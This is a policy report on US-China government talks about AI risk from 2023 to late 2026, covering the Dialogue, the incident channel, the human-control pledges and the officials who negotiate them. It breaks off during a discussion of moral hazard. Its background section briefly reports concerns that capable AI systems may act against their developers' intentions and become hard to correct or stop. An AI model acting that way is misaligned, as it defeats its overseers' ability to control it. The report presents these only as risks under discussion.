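# US-China talks on AI risk: their prospects and who represents the public

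## What have the United States and China agreed on AI so far?

Since 2023 the governments of the United States and China have talked, with long gaps, about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). In September 2026 Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping set up the Dialogue, a regular series of government talks that the United States calls the US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue and China calls the China-US AI Dialogue. They also agreed to create an incident channel, a direct line for each government to tell the other about a serious AI incident. After the two presidents met again in November, in the Chinese city of Shenzhen, Trump announced that they would establish "joint guardrails", meaning shared safety limits on AI, but he gave no terms for them.

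### Background

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability reached at the time. That level rises as the technology improves, so people writing rules for frontier models have to define which models count. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, expected the negotiators to begin with that sort of definition, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Private companies build most frontier models, so a government that makes promises about them is promising to control companies' conduct as well as its own.

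Officials and researchers in both countries discuss four kinds of risk. One is accidents and loss of control. An AI system may act in ways its developers did not intend, and more capable systems may be harder to correct or stop. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that it is "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control" over a vastly more capable superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A Chinese expert cited in aisafetychina's *China, US launch AI dialogue* warned that one country could mistake another's malfunctioning system for a deliberate attack. Tsinghua CISS, an international security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has the same worry about cyber incidents involving AI.

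Both governments worry that non-state actors such as terrorists and criminal gangs could misuse AI, according to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). The usual example is that AI could lower the technical barriers to causing harm with biological agents, which might give small groups or even individuals abilities that only advanced state laboratories once had. Tsinghua CISS argues that neither country would gain from this, and that this is a reason to keep talking even when relations are poor.

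Military use of AI raises a separate problem of speed. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than an adversary can. He said commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless someone has defined which decisions humans must make. He also conceded that nobody has yet worked out concrete scenarios of how an AI error might start or widen a war.

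The last risk comes from the rivalry between the two countries. If each believes that pausing for testing would give the other the lead, both may drop precautions they would rather keep. Trump has often reasoned this way in public. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) describes him as adamant, until November, that regulation would hold back American innovation and help China to lead. Frudd's *Bessent* (2026) reports that he told reporters that month, "Whoever wins SI wins," using his own abbreviation for "super intelligence".

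Both governments regard the United States and China as the leading AI powers. China's foreign ministry described them in almost those words in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), and Trump ranks the United States first and China second, with no other country close. If that ranking is right, a limit that both countries accepted would cover most frontier AI companies. If only one country accepted it, that country's industry would see it as helping the competitor. Other countries can regulate AI on their own territory, but they have little means of slowing a race between these two.

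Diplomats call talks between governments Track 1, and unofficial meetings of experts or former officials Track 2. Only Track 1 talks can commit a state to anything, but people in Track 2 talks can try out ideas that their governments are not ready to discuss. In 2024, Track 2 talks on nuclear policy continued between Chinese academics and American scholars and retired officials even though official US-China talks on nuclear arms had stalled, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. This section covers Track 1.

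A treaty binds its parties under international law, but either side can abandon a political commitment, such as a statement by two leaders, without breaking any law. A readout is even weaker evidence of agreement, because it is one government's account of a meeting and its drafters choose what to include. The public record of US-China agreements on AI contains no treaty, only political commitments, readouts, fact sheets and remarks to journalists. So for each item it matters whether both governments wrote it down, only one did, or an official just mentioned it afterwards.

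### Geneva and Lima, 2023 to 2024

Official exchanges began under President Joe Biden in November 2023, when the two governments recognised a need for formal talks on the risks and opportunities of AI. Their representatives met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 for the first official bilateral dialogue on the subject. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a study from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, describes the outcomes as modest.

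Part of the difficulty was that the two delegations wanted different things from the talks. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China saw them largely as part of a wider effort to steady relations, like earlier talks on climate. The United States wanted a specialised channel for managing security and technology risks. The choice of delegates reflected this. Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign-policy officials, which Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls a mismatch. Brookings also says the meeting focused on military applications of AI, though according to Asia Financial the talks apparently did not reach decisions about nuclear weapons.

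Biden and Xi took up that subject themselves in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, at their last meeting before Biden left office. The White House wrote that they had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It was less specific about other military uses, writing that the leaders had stressed the need to consider the risks carefully and to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". Asia Financial reported that the official Chinese summary also included the nuclear point.

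This was the first of two human-control pledges, statements by both leaders that people, not AI, must take certain military decisions. It was also the first time China had made such a statement, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024), a report by the American public radio network NPR. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called it an important first step for two nuclear powers towards managing a long-term strategic risk. Washington had spent months trying to overcome Beijing's resistance to any talks on nuclear arms. Official-level talks had resumed only briefly, and the US Defence Department expected China's stock of operational warheads to grow from about 500 to more than 1,000 by 2030. A joint statement on nuclear weapons therefore had some value, even though it didn't require either side to give up any warheads.

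However, the pledge covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the systems that inform that decision, such as software that interprets early-warning data or ranks a commander's options. A leader who acted on a false alarm from such software would still be keeping the pledge. The White House statement also includes no way for either country to verify the other's compliance. Verification would be hard to design, since neither country is likely to open its nuclear command system to the other's inspectors.

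The Geneva talks had no second round. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says the channel did not survive the change of administration in Washington in January 2025. The paper, published before the new talks began, judged the Lima statement to be the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached by then. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without an official dialogue while incidents involving frontier systems increased.

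### Beijing and New York, May to September 2026

Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 brought AI back onto the official agenda. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit opens with an agreement to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase both governments have repeated since. The clearest public statement on AI came from the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun, who said on 19 May that the two heads of state had constructive exchanges on AI and agreed to hold a dialogue between the two governments. According to The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*, he was confirming what the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had already said.

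In May, Beijing confirmed only that it intended to talk. Guo spoke of promoting the development of AI and improving its governance, for the benefit of both countries and the international community. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported his statement but gave no agenda, date or protocol for the talks.

In July, Reuters reported, citing several sources, that the Trump administration's first talks with China on AI would take place in September, before Xi's visit to Washington, with Bessent leading the American side. The Washington Examiner reported that Triolo did not expect the talks to solve any major problem.

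The two delegations met in New York on 20 September and discussed AI as part of wider consultations on economic and trade issues. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), which carries Xinhua's report, uses stock diplomatic terms, calling the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that the officials discussed sharing information about AI risks and warning each other early of potential threats. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that Bessent concentrated on creating the incident channel.

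In 2026, AI was discussed alongside tariffs in talks led by trade officials, whereas the 2024 Geneva meeting was devoted to AI and led by security and diplomatic officials. The change gave AI a place in talks that both presidents wanted to succeed, but it also meant that a trade dispute could now hold up work on AI safety.

### Washington, September 2026

Before Xi's state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September, Trump wrote on social media that super intelligence would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and that China's position was the same. At the White House, however, Xi said that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep the development of AI under human control. Both remarks appear in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

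According to Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), the Chinese readout of the talks on 24 September, Xi proposed that the two countries continue their AI dialogue, exchange views on risks and benefits, and work together to prevent the misuse of AI. He acknowledged that they compete, but said that each should develop its own strengths and not put up defences against the other. Trump replied, according to the same readout, that AI concerns the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking and cooperate more. In the same week, he told the American public that he wanted to leave the technology alone, which is compatible with supporting cooperation only as long as cooperation is limited to talks.

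Each government then published its own list of results. The American list is the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the state visit, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the fact sheet's clauses on AI. The Chinese list, in CCTV News' *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), has eight points, and the seventh deals with AI. The table shows the two side by side, with the Chinese translated.

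| Subject | American text (The White House) | Chinese text (CCTV News) |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US artificial intelligence dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree to establish" it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
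| Next meeting | "By November 2026" | In November of this year |
| Incidents | Agreement to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | Agreement to establish a communication channel for AI incidents |
| Terminology | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | No mention |

The Dialogue and the incident channel are the best-documented results of 2026, because both governments recorded them within a day of each other and in almost the same words. The two texts differ slightly on timing. The American "by November" would allow a meeting in October, whereas the Chinese wording, like the English version in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), sets it for November. Both texts also refer to the "next" exchange, so both governments were apparently counting an earlier one, most likely the New York talks, as the start of the series.

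The two texts differ on what to call the technology. The Korea Times reported that Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because, he says, it makes the intelligence sound fake, and that he has announced all US documents will use the "much more accurate" term. According to the White House, Xi agreed to use it too. The Chinese list does not include this agreement and uses the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence, *rengong zhineng*, throughout.

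The two titles refer to the same subject, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" simply as a replacement for "artificial intelligence". In technical writing, superintelligence usually means an AI far more capable than people in almost every field. Under that definition the talks would be much narrower, and a channel reserved for incidents involving superintelligence might never be used, since few people claim that such a system exists. The dispute does show that an American text can present as agreed something that is absent from the Chinese one, which also happened in November with more important matters.

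Beijing later moved slightly towards the American usage. Xinhua's September readout translated Trump's remarks with the ordinary term, *rengong zhineng* ("artificial intelligence"). Its readout of the November meeting used *chaoji zhineng* ("super intelligence") in Trump's remarks and kept *rengong zhineng* for Xi's. Trump told reporters that Xi liked the new name too, according to KJZZ, but the Chinese readout suggests only that Beijing will quote the term when Trump uses it.

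Neither text limits what anyone may build or deploy. An incident channel is a confidence-building measure, a step that reduces misunderstanding without restricting technology, and the September texts leave most of its design open. Berkowitz pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to report or what a notification would contain. Without an agreed threshold, each government can decide that a given incident need not be reported.

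The Chinese list also includes an agreement by the two armed forces to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. The memorandum is separate from the AI items, but a military line could be useful if an AI system caused an incident between the two forces. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit brought no major breakthroughs but that analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating. Two days later, Beijing described the Dialogue as an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

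### Shenzhen, November 2026

The two presidents met for the third time that year on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent had said the meeting would advance the Dialogue, whose purpose was to guard against shared risks and prevent a misunderstanding between the two systems. He also expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before their release and in keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The September texts do not mention testing, and an exchange of methods would be the first item in the talks to bear on how companies develop frontier models.

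Three people briefed on the preparations told Reuters that the emergency channel for AI incidents was not yet operational and that communication on AI had so far relied largely on direct contact between senior officials, as VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported on 16 November. They added that other planned talks would deal with potential misuse of the technology.

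The written record of the Shenzhen meeting is mainly Chinese. In the Xinhua readout by 杨 and 王 (2026), *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, only one sentence of Xi's remarks concerns AI. He said that China and the United States should strengthen communication and coordination, guard against AI security risks, and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The Chinese word *anquan* can mean "safety" or "security", so the sentence covers accidents as well as attacks. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) uses the narrower English phrase "security risks". In the Xinhua readout, Trump names super intelligence, along with farm products and energy, as an area for closer cooperation. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their "constructive strategic stability" relationship, but the readout does not connect that plan with AI. It also does not mention a military pledge,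 guardrails, or the progress of the incident channel.

Everything else came from American officials talking to journalists. On the day of the meeting, Trump told NBC that he and Xi both thought it would be good to have at least minimal limits on superintelligence. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to 張 (2026), *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*.

Bessent revealed the second human-control pledge the next day in an interview with the business channel CNBC, counting it among the major achievements of Trump's trip. His words, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, contain at least two different promises. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", which would cover everything from logistics to the choice of targets. He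 then said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The narrower version would allow AI to take smaller actions without a human and let each government decide which actions are major.

The 2026 pledge is broader than the Lima pledge of 2024 because it extends beyond nuclear weapons, but it is weaker in two respects. First, the Lima text requires human *control* over a decision, while Bessent spoke of human *involvement*, which would include an officer approving a machine's proposal after a few seconds' glance. Second, the new pledge is less well documented. Both governments put the 2024 pledge in writing, but VOA reported that the 2026 pledge was not in any written statement released after the talks. Xi's sentence on human control in the Chinese readout concerns AI in general and does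 not mention armed forces. Xi may well have agreed to what Bessent described, but until Beijing confirms it, the pledge rests on one participant's summary. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the pledge would work in practice or how anyone would monitor compliance.

Trump announced the joint guardrails on the same day, 20 November, at a White House press conference. He said the problem with super intelligence is that "it may be too super", and so "President Xi and I agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails". KJZZ found no further information on what the guardrails would look like, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. Trump spoke to a Fox News reporter of "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but said he would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of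 dollars of value", according to Frudd.

The announcement was still a change in stated American policy. Two months earlier Trump had wanted to leave the technology exactly where it was, and now he was telling the public that he and Xi had agreed on the need for limits. But it is the least substantial agreement between the two countries on record, because Trump announced something the two presidents were going to do, and by his own account they had not discussed what it would mean.

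It remains unclear whether the Dialogue met in November, as both governments had promised. News reports from that month describe no separate session, and neither government appears to have published a record of one. In September The Korea Times suspected that the "next exchange" would be the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen, and Bessent's speech of 10 November fits that reading. If it is correct, the two governments kept their promise with a conversation between leaders who also had to make time for trade, Taiwan and narcotics. Officials may also have met privately at the summit to discuss testing or misuse, but no account of such a meeting has become public. The next scheduled event is the G20 summit of major economies in Miami in December 2026. Xi said during his September visit that he intended to attend, according to Hürriyet Daily News.

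## Who negotiates for each side?

Security officials handled the US-China talks on AI in 2024. Trade officials took over in 2026, led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent for the United States and Vice-Premier He Lifeng for China. Neither government appears to have published a full list of its delegates for the 2026 talks, so the table includes several officials who have been mentioned but whose participation is unconfirmed.

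| Person | Post at the time | Part in the AI talks |
|---|---|---|
| Tarun Chhabra | Senior director for technology and national security, US National Security Council | Joint head of the American side, Geneva, May 2024 |
| Seth Center | Acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology, US State Department | Joint head of the American side, Geneva, May 2024 |
| Yang Tao | Head of the North American and Oceanian department, Chinese foreign ministry | Head of the Chinese side, Geneva, May 2024 |
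| Scott Bessent | US treasury secretary | Head of the American side, New York, September 2026 |
| Jamieson Greer | US trade representative | Took part in New York |
| He Lifeng | Chinese vice-premier | Head of the Chinese side, New York, September 2026 |
| Liao Min | Chinese vice-minister of finance | With He at trade talks in May 2026; part in the AI talks unconfirmed |
| Li Chenggang | Chinese vice-minister of commerce | With He at trade talks in May 2026; part in the AI talks unconfirmed |
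| Michael Kratsios | Director, White House Office of Science and Technology Policy | Possible participant, never confirmed |
| Yin Hejun | Chinese minister of science and technology | Possible participant, never confirmed |
| Ding Xuexiang | Chinese vice-premier, senior to He | Possible participant, never confirmed |

### From Geneva to New York

Chhabra and Center both worked on technology, but for security and diplomatic institutions. Yang's department handles all aspects of relations with the United States. Besides diplomats, China sent officials to Geneva from its science and industry ministries, its economic planning agency and its internet regulator. The mismatch Brookings described, with American technical experts facing Chinese political officials, therefore fairly describes who led each side but not everyone who attended.

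Bessent's role grew partly because another post fell vacant. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been the White House's AI and cryptocurrency "czar", left that post in March 2026 and became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The two countries' trade teams had already begun to discuss AI with each other, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). By the Beijing summit in May, Bessent was the official explaining American AI policy to the press.

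In July, Quartz (2026), drawing on Reuters, reported that Beijing would take about a month to decide which ministries to send and wanted technical rather than political discussions. Washington had wanted something similar in 2024. But the officials China Daily named at the New York talks in September, He, Bessent and Greer, all work on economic policy.

In *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit* (Mueller, 2026), Bessent calls the same meeting a "very successful engagement with the Chinese on trade and AI". The officials discussed setting up a formal dialogue on AI and how to put into operation the Board of Trade, a new body that is to agree on tariff cuts. Neither account mentions any Chinese technical specialists.

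The evidence for the unconfirmed names varies. Daily Sabah's *Top US, Chinese officials hold talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026) places Liao and Li beside He at Incheon airport in South Korea on 13 May, where He and Bessent prepared for the Beijing summit. Either would be a natural deputy for He, since Li was China's lead trade negotiator and Liao's ministry is the nearest Chinese equivalent of the US Treasury. But nobody described the Incheon meeting as a negotiation on AI. No public record shows Kratsios, Yin or Ding attending. Their participation would have changed the character of the talks, because Kratsios and Yin run science policy and Ding sits on the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group at the top of the Chinese Communist Party.

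### Which institutions have a seat

The US Treasury manages the government's finances, enforces financial sanctions and leads the screening of foreign investments for security risks. Greer's office negotiates trade agreements and tariffs. He Lifeng oversees economic and financial policy for the Chinese leadership. None of the three is responsible for testing frontier models or supervising the companies that build them.

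A finance ministry has its own reasons to worry about AI, since banks and payment systems are obvious targets for cyberattacks. Bessent's first public description of the talks reflected this concern. In May he told the television channel CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol to make sure that "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". According to Fudan University, analysts thought one of the feared scenarios was an attack by criminals or terrorists on the global financial system. The Fudan researchers also noted that Bessent's framing moved the discussion away from military competition between the two states and towards their common enemies.

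Several kinds of institution with relevant knowledge are missing from the public record of the 2026 talks, most obviously the bodies that test AI models. The American one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, belongs to the Commerce Department. China has no single equivalent, though several of its research institutions work together as the China AI Safety and Development Association. In November, Bessent spoke of exchanging testing methods, but his own department does not do this testing, so he would need to borrow experts from Commerce. Soon afterwards, he criticised the Commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, on television.

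The armed forces are missing too. No public account mentions a defence official from either country negotiating the human-control pledge that Bessent announced in November, although it directly concerns the military. The two militaries are working on a separate memorandum about crisis communication, so they may prefer to deal with AI there. But officers would have to turn "major military action" into orders a commander could follow, and if they don't help draft the pledge, the two chains of command may interpret it differently.

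Health and labour ministries have no known part either. If someone used AI to make a biological weapon, health agencies would be among the first to detect and deal with the outbreak. Quartz lists disruption to employment among the problems both governments are struggling with, but neither side appears to have put it on the agenda. Legislators don't take part either. That is normal while governments are still exploring what they might agree on, but it would matter more if the joint guardrails required new laws to bind private companies.

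Public statements also do not identify who would staff the incident channel or explain what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A treasury is not the obvious place to run the channel, since someone would have to receive a technical warning at any hour, judge whether it was credible and reach the companies or military units concerned.

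### Is it a good idea to let finance officials lead?

Supporters of the arrangement can point to both negotiators' access to their leaders. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, a Bloomberg report, calls Bessent the lead American official on relations with China. Bessent travels with the president and speaks for him, and He Lifeng has a comparable position in Beijing. Their ranks are close enough that each can settle points the Geneva delegates would have had to refer to their superiors.

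Bessent and He also have to talk regularly about tariffs and investment whether or not they make progress on AI, so they can take AI up again without a new diplomatic effort each time. The earlier channel between Chhabra, Center and Yang covered little besides AI, and it lapsed when the American administration changed.

The results give this argument some support, since the economic channel produced the Dialogue and the plan for an incident channel within months. But the negotiators deserve less credit than this suggests, because both presidents wanted something to announce at three summits in one year and might have obtained the same short texts through their foreign ministries. Access to a leader also helps only as far as the leader is committed. On 29 September, days after the state visit that established the Dialogue, Trump said that he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI, according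 to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*.

The first objection to a finance-led delegation is its lack of technical depth. An incident channel needs a definition of an incident and a testing rule needs a specified test, but the 2026 texts contain neither. Inexperience may explain this, though negotiators also choose vague words when they understand a problem but cannot agree on it. The two principals could easily add expertise if they wanted to, by keeping the political decisions for themselves and giving the drafting to a working group of specialists. Beijing seems to have asked for roughly this in July.

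The other objection is harder to answer: when the same people negotiate everything, they can trade one issue for another, and could give up a safety measure to get something else. The agenda before the Beijing summit offered several possible trades. According to Daily Sabah, American officials expected China to announce purchases of Boeing aircraft, farm products and energy. Beijing wanted looser American controls on advanced semiconductors, and the two sides were considering whether to extend a truce over Chinese exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers and arms makers need. A president can announce an aircraft order and its dollar value the same day, but nobody sees the accident that a testing standard prevents, so a negotiator under pressure for results has a reason to undervalue the standard.

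There is no public evidence that either side has made such a bargain, and one episode is evidence against it. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the United States tightened its scrutiny of chip exports to several countries and restricted Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips. Mint reported that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote that rule, although the Commerce Department issued it. The timing would be strange if Bessent had been offering chip access in exchange for Chinese goodwill. The episode does not settle the matter, because outsiders can see the controls a government imposes but not the safety proposals its negotiators drop before a meeting.

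Keeping chips out of the AI talks would be difficult. The Fudan researchers regard chips as the most practical and easily checked test of whether both sides are sincere about the dialogue, so at least some Chinese experts do not see them as a separate trade question. American accounts of whether chip export controls came up at the Beijing summit conflicted. Greer said they had not been a major topic, while Trump said first that they hadn't come up and then that they had.

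The economic channel looks well suited to starting talks but not to writing their technical terms. The danger of a bad trade is real but unproven, and it would be smaller if the specialists had their own agenda and published what they agreed on.

### Business leaders at the summits

The White House published a list of 16 business leaders accompanying Trump to Beijing in May. It did not include Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, the American company whose chips power most advanced AI. He boarded the president's aircraft during a refuelling stop in Alaska on 13 May. According to Fudan University, unnamed Nvidia sources told the Chinese news outlet Caixin and others that the company had arranged this two days earlier, though it looked like a last-minute invitation. On 14 May, Huang attended the welcome banquet at the Great Hall of the People. The Straits Times reported that he also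 attended the Washington summit in September.

Business leaders travelled on the aircraft or attended a banquet, but no public account puts Huang or any other executive in the negotiating sessions between Bessent and He. The trip did give business leaders time near both governments' decision-makers. During the summit, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had approved purchases of Nvidia's H200 chip by around ten Chinese companies, with up to 75,000 chips for each customer. The timing alone does not show that Huang's presence had any effect. Nvidia had delivered none of the chips by late May, and the Fudan researchers attribute the delay partly to Chinese caution about depending on American supplies.

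Executives have had more regular access to the president at home. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) reported in early October that Huang and Sacks were both still advising Trump on AI. Huang had visited the White House on 29 September to discuss AI safety, and technology executives signed a voluntary commitment there that week to police themselves. Huang, whose company has a direct financial interest in chip sales to China, was therefore advising the president while the government was negotiating with China about AI. That arrangement deserves attention regardless of the publicity about Huang's private life.

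### The Jensen Huang case

In October 2026 The New York Times reported that American authorities were investigating Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman and former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company. The newspaper described a close relationship between her and Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang (no relation), and wrote that US intelligence officials believed she was working for China's Ministry of State Security, according to CBS News' *Nvidia investigates CEO Jensen Huang*. Megaspeed is one of Nvidia's largest customers in Southeast Asia and bought more than $4.8 billion of its chips in two years.

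Jensen Huang has admitted part of this. In a message to employees on 8 November, he apologised for being unfaithful to his wife. Neither that message nor the board's statement of the same day named another person, as The Tech Portal's *Nvidia board opens investigation after reports that CEO Jensen Huang was targeted* (2026) noted. Mint later reported that he had confirmed a relationship with Alice Huang. Trump publicly defended Huang and said Huang had told him he had no idea the person in question was a spy.

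The claims that Alice Huang was an agent and that she passed information to Beijing are allegations based on press reports and unnamed officials. NDTV Profit's *Jensen Huang Under Investigation* mentions a classified American memo behind some of the reporting and a claim that investigators suspected her of smuggling advanced chips into China, but it stresses that nobody has proved these claims. China's foreign ministry has dismissed the spying accusations as groundless. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It told Reuters that inspections by American and Malaysian authorities and by Nvidia had found no evidence of illegal transfers, according to Hindustan Times' *Scott Bessent blames Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department for delay*.

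Nvidia's board opened an independent investigation on 8 November. Nvidia said the board had no reason to believe that national security or company secrets had been compromised, and that it had confidence in Huang. The board's independent members then hired Joon H. Kim, a former acting US attorney in New York, and his law firm to carry out the inquiry. On 12 November Nvidia announced, without giving a reason, that Huang had resigned as president, chief executive and board member with immediate effect. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive.

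American officials have said little about what the affair means for relations with China. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called it an internal corporate matter. Bessent said Huang's name had not come up in his conversations with the Chinese, and Trump said he had not raised the matter with Xi. Nothing published suggests that Huang or Alice Huang influenced the Dialogue. If true, the allegations would matter mainly because someone working for one government had been close to an adviser to the other's president.

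### Bessent against Lutnick

The case also exposed a dispute between Treasury Secretary Bessent and Commerce Secretary Lutnick. The Commerce Department decides which foreign companies go on the Entity List, which subjects them to extra licensing requirements for American technology. On 13 November Bessent told CNBC that the Treasury, the State and Defense departments and Greer's office had wanted Megaspeed on an export-control list for months. Commerce had not acted. "Commerce has the pen," he said, a remark that gave Lotz (2026) the headline *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*. Broadband Breakfast's *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026), an Associated Press report, called it an unusually public rebuke of a colleague. Two days before the interview, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation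 with Lutnick over China chip security* that he had also confronted Lutnick in private.

Lutnick and Bessent also disagree about selling American chips to China. KJZZ describes Lutnick as in favour, a position Huang shared, and Bessent as more hawkish. The New York Times reported that Lutnick had resisted tighter limits on sales of Nvidia's more advanced chips. The White House said on 12 November that Trump had complete confidence in Lutnick. He nevertheless faces questions from both parties in Congress, and Financial Express' *Why is US Treasury secy Bessent criticising Commerce chief Lutnick* cites a CBS News report that he has agreed to testify before the Senate Banking Committee on 10 December.

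The dispute affects the talks because access to advanced chips is the concession China would most plausibly want in exchange for limits on AI. Bessent leads the negotiations, but a colleague who disagrees with him has formal authority over chip exports. Bessent can therefore keep a promise to loosen or maintain the controls only if the president is willing to enforce it on Commerce. The November rule suggests that Trump was willing, at least then, since the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it for Commerce. Asked about divisions in the cabinet, Bessent said that everyone was committed to following Trump's instructions.

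Those instructions are hard to make out. Hindustan Times quotes Bessent as saying that Trump had made it very clear that China should receive no Nvidia chips above the A100. Yet the administration had licensed the H200, a newer and more powerful chip, for sale to Chinese companies. Trump said on 20 November that he wanted to sell China only "older chips", and that he would accept selling none. A Chinese negotiator could infer at least three different American chip policies from these statements and decisions.

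The split suggests that the finance-led channel is less soft on China than its critics might expect, because the official who leads the talks is also the one pressing for stricter enforcement. That makes him somewhat less likely to readily give up safety measures for commercial access, though he could still trade them for farm purchases or rare earths.

### Does the Super Intelligence Force take part?

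On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate the federal government's work on AI. The other leaders he named were Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who directs the government's personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff. Clayton is a former Wall Street lawyer and financial regulator with no background in the technology industry, as Khaleej Times noted.

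No public source gives the Force a role in the talks with China, and its known work is domestic. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should do about them. *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) describes its focus as using existing law to make AI companies behave responsibly. At its first meeting, it arranged a risk study to be led by Sacks's advisory council and set up committees on incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*.

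Trump asked the Force to consult people who take no part in the Dialogue. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations among them, alongside AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. But there is no known arrangement for passing their views to Bessent.

In July, before the Force existed, Clayton said that the United States could still work with Beijing "on the world stage economically". Quaggin (2026) reported in *Trump intel pick to play ‘helpful’ role in agreeing economic strategy* that he expected to help in that area. Since taking charge of the Force, he has spoken of China mainly as a competitor and said that the risk of not being first in AI is high.

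The Force could still affect the talks indirectly. Its charter includes a review of how the government learns about breaches, hacks and other AI incidents. Washington can warn Beijing only about incidents it knows of, and private companies run most of the systems involved. If the review led those companies to report incidents faster or more fully, Washington would have more to share through the incident channel.

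## Do the negotiators bear the costs of the outcome?

A worldwide catastrophe would threaten the officials who negotiate over AI as much as anyone else, but most smaller harms would fall on other people. According to an old argument in political philosophy, people take too much risk when others would suffer the harm. This argument applies only partly to the US-China talks, and it applies better to ordinary incidents than to a worldwide catastrophe.

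### From Kant to moral hazard

Immanuel Kant's 1795 essay *Perpetual Peace* applied the argument to war. If citizens have to consent to a war, he wrote, they will hesitate, because they must fight it, pay for it, repair the damage and carry the debt. A ruler who treats the state as his property doesn't have to give up his banquets or his hunting, so he can go to war for trivial reasons and leave the diplomats to justify it. Kant's remedy was to give the people who suffer from war a say through representative government, rather than to make rulers suffer more.

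Economists would call this a principal-agent problem, in which someone acting for others may have different interests and know things they do not. One form is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else would bear the losses. A fully insured driver, for example, may park less carefully. Bessent and He act for their presidents, who claim to act for their countries, and both men know far more about the talks than either public does.

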